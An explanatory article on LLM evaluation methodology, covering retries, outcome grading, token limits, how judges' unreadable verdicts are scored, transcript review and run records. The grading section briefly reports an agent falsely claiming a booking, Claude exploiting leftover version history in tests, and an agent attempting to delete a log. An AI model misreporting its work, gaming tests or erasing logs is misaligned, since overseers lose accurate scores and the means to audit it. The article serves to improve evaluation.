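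A better schema has a status field before the answer, with values such as "answered", "declined" and "unable to answer". The model may then decline more often because the schema lists that option, so evaluators shouldn't compare refusal rates from tests with and without the field. Anthropic similarly recommends letting judges return "Unknown" when they have too little information, so that they don't invent a verdict.

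Retry messages can give the model hints. If a model answers 3.5 and the software replies that the answer must be a whole number, the message reveals that 3.5 is wrong, unless the original prompt already required a whole number. If a model refuses and the software replies "choose A, B, C or D", this pressures the model to comply. A neutral message is the same after every format failure and adds nothing to the original instructions, for example: "The software could not read your reply. Send the same answer again in the format described above."

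Even a neutral retry can raise the score by giving the model a second attempt. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and the software can read 80 of the replies. Of those 80, 60 are right, and 6 of the 20 unreadable replies also contain right answers, so the model has solved 66 questions. If it restates its answers when asked, the score after the retry is at most 66%. If it works through the 20 problems again and gets 12 right, the score is 72%, and the extra six points come from the second attempt. The harness should store both replies so that the evaluator can count how many answers changed.

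One retry is a reasonable default for measuring ability. A test meant to predict how a product will perform should instead copy the product's retry policy, such as the repeated corrections in Verma's test.

Two papers allow fewer retries. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) never asks a judge again after a parsing failure. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) retries only when one model, Jev 1.14, rejects an input as too long. The retry is the identical request with a higher limit, so it can't hint at the answer.

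### Grading the result instead of the path

An agent may say that it has booked a flight when no booking exists. Anthropic distinguishes this message from the outcome, which is whether the reservation is in the database. A grader that checks the database doesn't depend on how the agent words its report. Anthropic also advises against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid methods that the test's designers didn't expect. For tasks with several parts, it suggests partial credit, so an agent that identifies a customer's problem but fails to issue the refund scores higher than one that fails immediately.

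The drawback of this approach is that an agent can reach the right result by the wrong means. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left behind by earlier attempts, which a check of the finished code wouldn't reveal. The same weakness let an agent that did nothing pass 38% of TauBench's airline tasks.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, recommends reviewing transcripts for cheating, closing loopholes in the tasks and stating the rules clearly in the prompt. With this approach, the agent's steps don't affect the ordinary score, but someone still has a reason to examine them. In a safety test, those steps may be what the evaluator wants to measure. If an agent tries to delete a log and fails, the system is unchanged, and a grader that checks only the final state would give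 the agent full marks.

### Token budgets

The evaluator also has to decide how long a reply may be. *ATLAS* reports results for five models with limits of about 32,000 and 64,000 tokens:

| Model | 32k limit | 64k limit | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 42.9% | 43.7% | 0.8 |
| o3 (high effort) | 33.8% | 36.6% | 2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.3% | 36.6% | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-2507 | 26.1% | 27.6% | 1.5 |
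| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 25.3% | 26.4% | 1.1 |

The gains are small, but they erase Gemini's lead over o3. Truncation may not explain all of them. A higher limit can recover at most the share of replies that the lower limit cut off, and *ATLAS* gives o3's truncation rate as 1.58%, less than its 2.8-point gain. Chance could account for the rest, or the truncation figure may come from a different effort setting, since that table doesn't specify one for o3.

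The comparison omits the two models with the most truncation, Grok-4 at 10.38% and Doubao-Seed-1.6-thinking at 8.22%. Grok-4 scored 34.1% with the lower limit. If its truncation rate was the same on these questions, its score with unlimited tokens could be as high as 44.5%. The score would probably be much lower, since long replies tend to come from hard questions, but only a rerun could determine it.

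Longer replies cost more and take more time, but a generous token limit adds almost no cost when a model answers briefly, because it is only a ceiling. For this reason, *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) allowed every judge up to 1,024 tokens, even though the verdict is a single word, letter or number. Under a tight limit, a judge that starts with an introduction may run out of tokens before its verdict, and the software may record the fragment as its answer. The study didn't measure how often this would have happened.

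Whatever the token limit, the harness should save the reason each reply stopped. *LeanReviewBench* reports only the total number of missing judgements, so readers can't tell from its published results whether the models ran out of tokens or broke the format.

### Three ways to count an unreadable judgement

A judge that grades the replies can also produce unreadable output. The three 2026 papers above handle this differently, and each choice changes what the score means.

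*JudgeSense* tests whether 25 judges give the same verdict when only the wording of the instruction changes. Bellibatlu and colleagues sort responses into verdicts, refusals and malformed outputs. They identify refusals by the provider's stop signal, such as "refusal" from Anthropic or "content_filter" from services that follow OpenAI's format. A malformed output counts as a disagreement because the judge completed a reply. The main score excludes refusals, but a second, stricter score counts them as disagreements too.

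Separating refusals from malformed output matters most for a Claude Sonnet model used as a judge on a task about medical search results. It refused in 24.7% of calls and gave malformed output in another 22.4%, while a Claude Haiku model refused none. Software that labels both as parsing failures would have reported a failure rate of about 47% for Sonnet, with refusals making up more than half of the failures. The stop signal can miss refusals written in ordinary words, so the malformed outputs may also include some refusals.

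Broadwater sends the same harmful prompts to models many times and has GPT-4o mini label the replies. If the software can't read the judge's label, it records "unknown" and counts this as a safety failure by the tested model. This rule is cautious, but it can attribute the judge's formatting errors to the tested model. It didn't affect these results, because none of the 72,620 judgements were recorded as "unknown". Some judgements may still have been malformed, because the software removes code fences, then looks for a JSON object and, as a last resort, searches the text for the name of a label.

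The definition of failure had a much larger effect. If only harmful replies count as failures, Gemma 3N E4B fails 4.25 times as often as gpt-oss-20b. The ratio rises to 11.37 if replies that don't clearly refuse also count, and falls to 2.49 if gibberish counts too. The judge labelled 6.1% of gpt-oss-20b's replies as gibberish, a category that includes incoherent cut-off text. Truncation or a server fault could therefore have made the model look less safe.

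*LeanReviewBench* tests models on whether a statement in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, means the same as the original mathematics. Qiu and colleagues count a missing judgement as wrong when they calculate accuracy, but leave it out of precision (the share of reported mismatches that are real), recall (the share of real mismatches that the model finds) and F1, which combines the two.

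Gemma 4 E4B gave 188 readable judgements on the 197 tasks with a short prompt, but only 42 with a long prompt that required a written analysis in JSON. Its F1 rose from 0.326 to 0.667, while its accuracy fell from 49.2% to 13.7%. The published figures imply that it correctly identified 22 of the 110 mismatches with the short prompt and 15 with the long one. If missing judgements counted as missed mismatches, F1 would have fallen from about 0.31 to 0.23. Qiu and colleagues rightly warn against reading the higher F1 as an improvement.

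A constructed example shows how far the three rules can move the same result. A judge checks 100 replies, of which 40 are harmful:

| Replies | Judged harmful | Judged harmless | Judge refused | Malformed output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 harmful | 24 | 4 | 10 | 2 |
| 60 harmless | 3 | 49 | 2 | 6 |

Applied to this judge's accuracy and recall, the rules give:

| Treatment of the 20 missing verdicts | Accuracy | Harmful replies caught |
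|---|---|---|
| *JudgeSense*: drop refusals, count malformed output against the judge | 73 of 88 (83.0%) | 24 of 30 (80.0%) |
| *JudgeSense*, harsher figure: count both against the judge | 73 of 100 (73.0%) | 24 of 40 (60.0%) |
| Broadwater: treat every missing verdict as "harmful" | 85 of 100 (85.0%) | 36 of 40 (90.0%) |
| *LeanReviewBench*: keep failures in accuracy, drop them from recall | 73 of 100 (73.0%) | 24 of 28 (85.7%) |

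The judge recognised 24 of the 40 harmful replies. Broadwater's rule credits it with another 12 only because they were harmful, although the judge returned no verdict on them.

The rule also affects the tested model's score. The true harmful rate is 40%, but the evaluator would report 47% by counting missing verdicts as harmful, or 33.8% by dropping them. Counting missing verdicts against the judge makes sense when choosing a judge, but when measuring the tested model, it is safer to report the range from 27% to 47% and have people read the 20 replies that lack verdicts.

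### Transcripts and records

Separate labels are useful only if they are accurate, and checking them means reading transcripts, the full records of what a model received and did. Anthropic doesn't accept a score at face value until someone has read some of the transcripts. It checks whether failures seem fair, meaning that a reader can see what the agent got wrong and why. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 transcripts from the institute's own tests. The quality problems it found included refusals and faults in tool use. Reading that many transcripts by hand is slow, and CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* points to AI tools as a way to extend the review. Like any other judge, those tools need to be checked against human labels.

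Official guidance is recent and voluntary. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which builds on the draft and refers readers to it for more detail. The July document recommends reading failed runs for formatting errors and subtle refusals, and comparing early results with published scores to catch faults such as a wrong chat template. It mainly covers capability tests and leaves out agents and dedicated refusal tests.

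The document also calls for the same scoring rules for every model, but allows prompts to differ if the aim is to find each model's best performance. Like METR, the network recommends adjusting prompts on one set of questions and taking the final score from another.

For each run, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends keeping the full inputs and outputs, the judge's replies, the model version, the provider, the prompt templates, the scoring settings and the identifier of the exact code. It also suggests version numbers in which the last digit marks a bug fix. This numbering could make a parser change look minor, yet letting a parser accept a pair of brackets raised Llama-3.2-11B's ScienceQA score by almost 30 points. Evaluators should therefore regrade older outputs after any change to a parser.

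### A specimen report

This report describes a hypothetical exam of 1,000 questions with one attempt at each. Under the strict parser, the replies divide into 900 readable answers, 58 complete but unreadable replies, 30 truncated replies and 12 refusals. The lenient parser recovers answers from 50 of the 58 unreadable replies, and 45 of those answers are right.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Strict score | 72.0% (720 of 1,000) |
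| Lenient score | 76.5% (765 of 1,000) |
| Score after one neutral format retry | 76.4%; 58 retries, 3 changed answers |
| Unreadable rate | 5.8% with the strict parser, 0.8% with the lenient one |
| Truncation rate | 3.0%, with a limit of 32,768 tokens |
| Refusal rate | 1.2%, confirmed by a human reader |
| Highest possible score if all truncated and still unreadable replies were right | 80.3% |
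| Parser versions | strict 2.1.0, lenient 1.3.0 |
| Template versions | prompt 4.0.0, chat template 1.2.0 |
| Other records | model version, provider, reasoning effort, code identifier, link to stored outputs |
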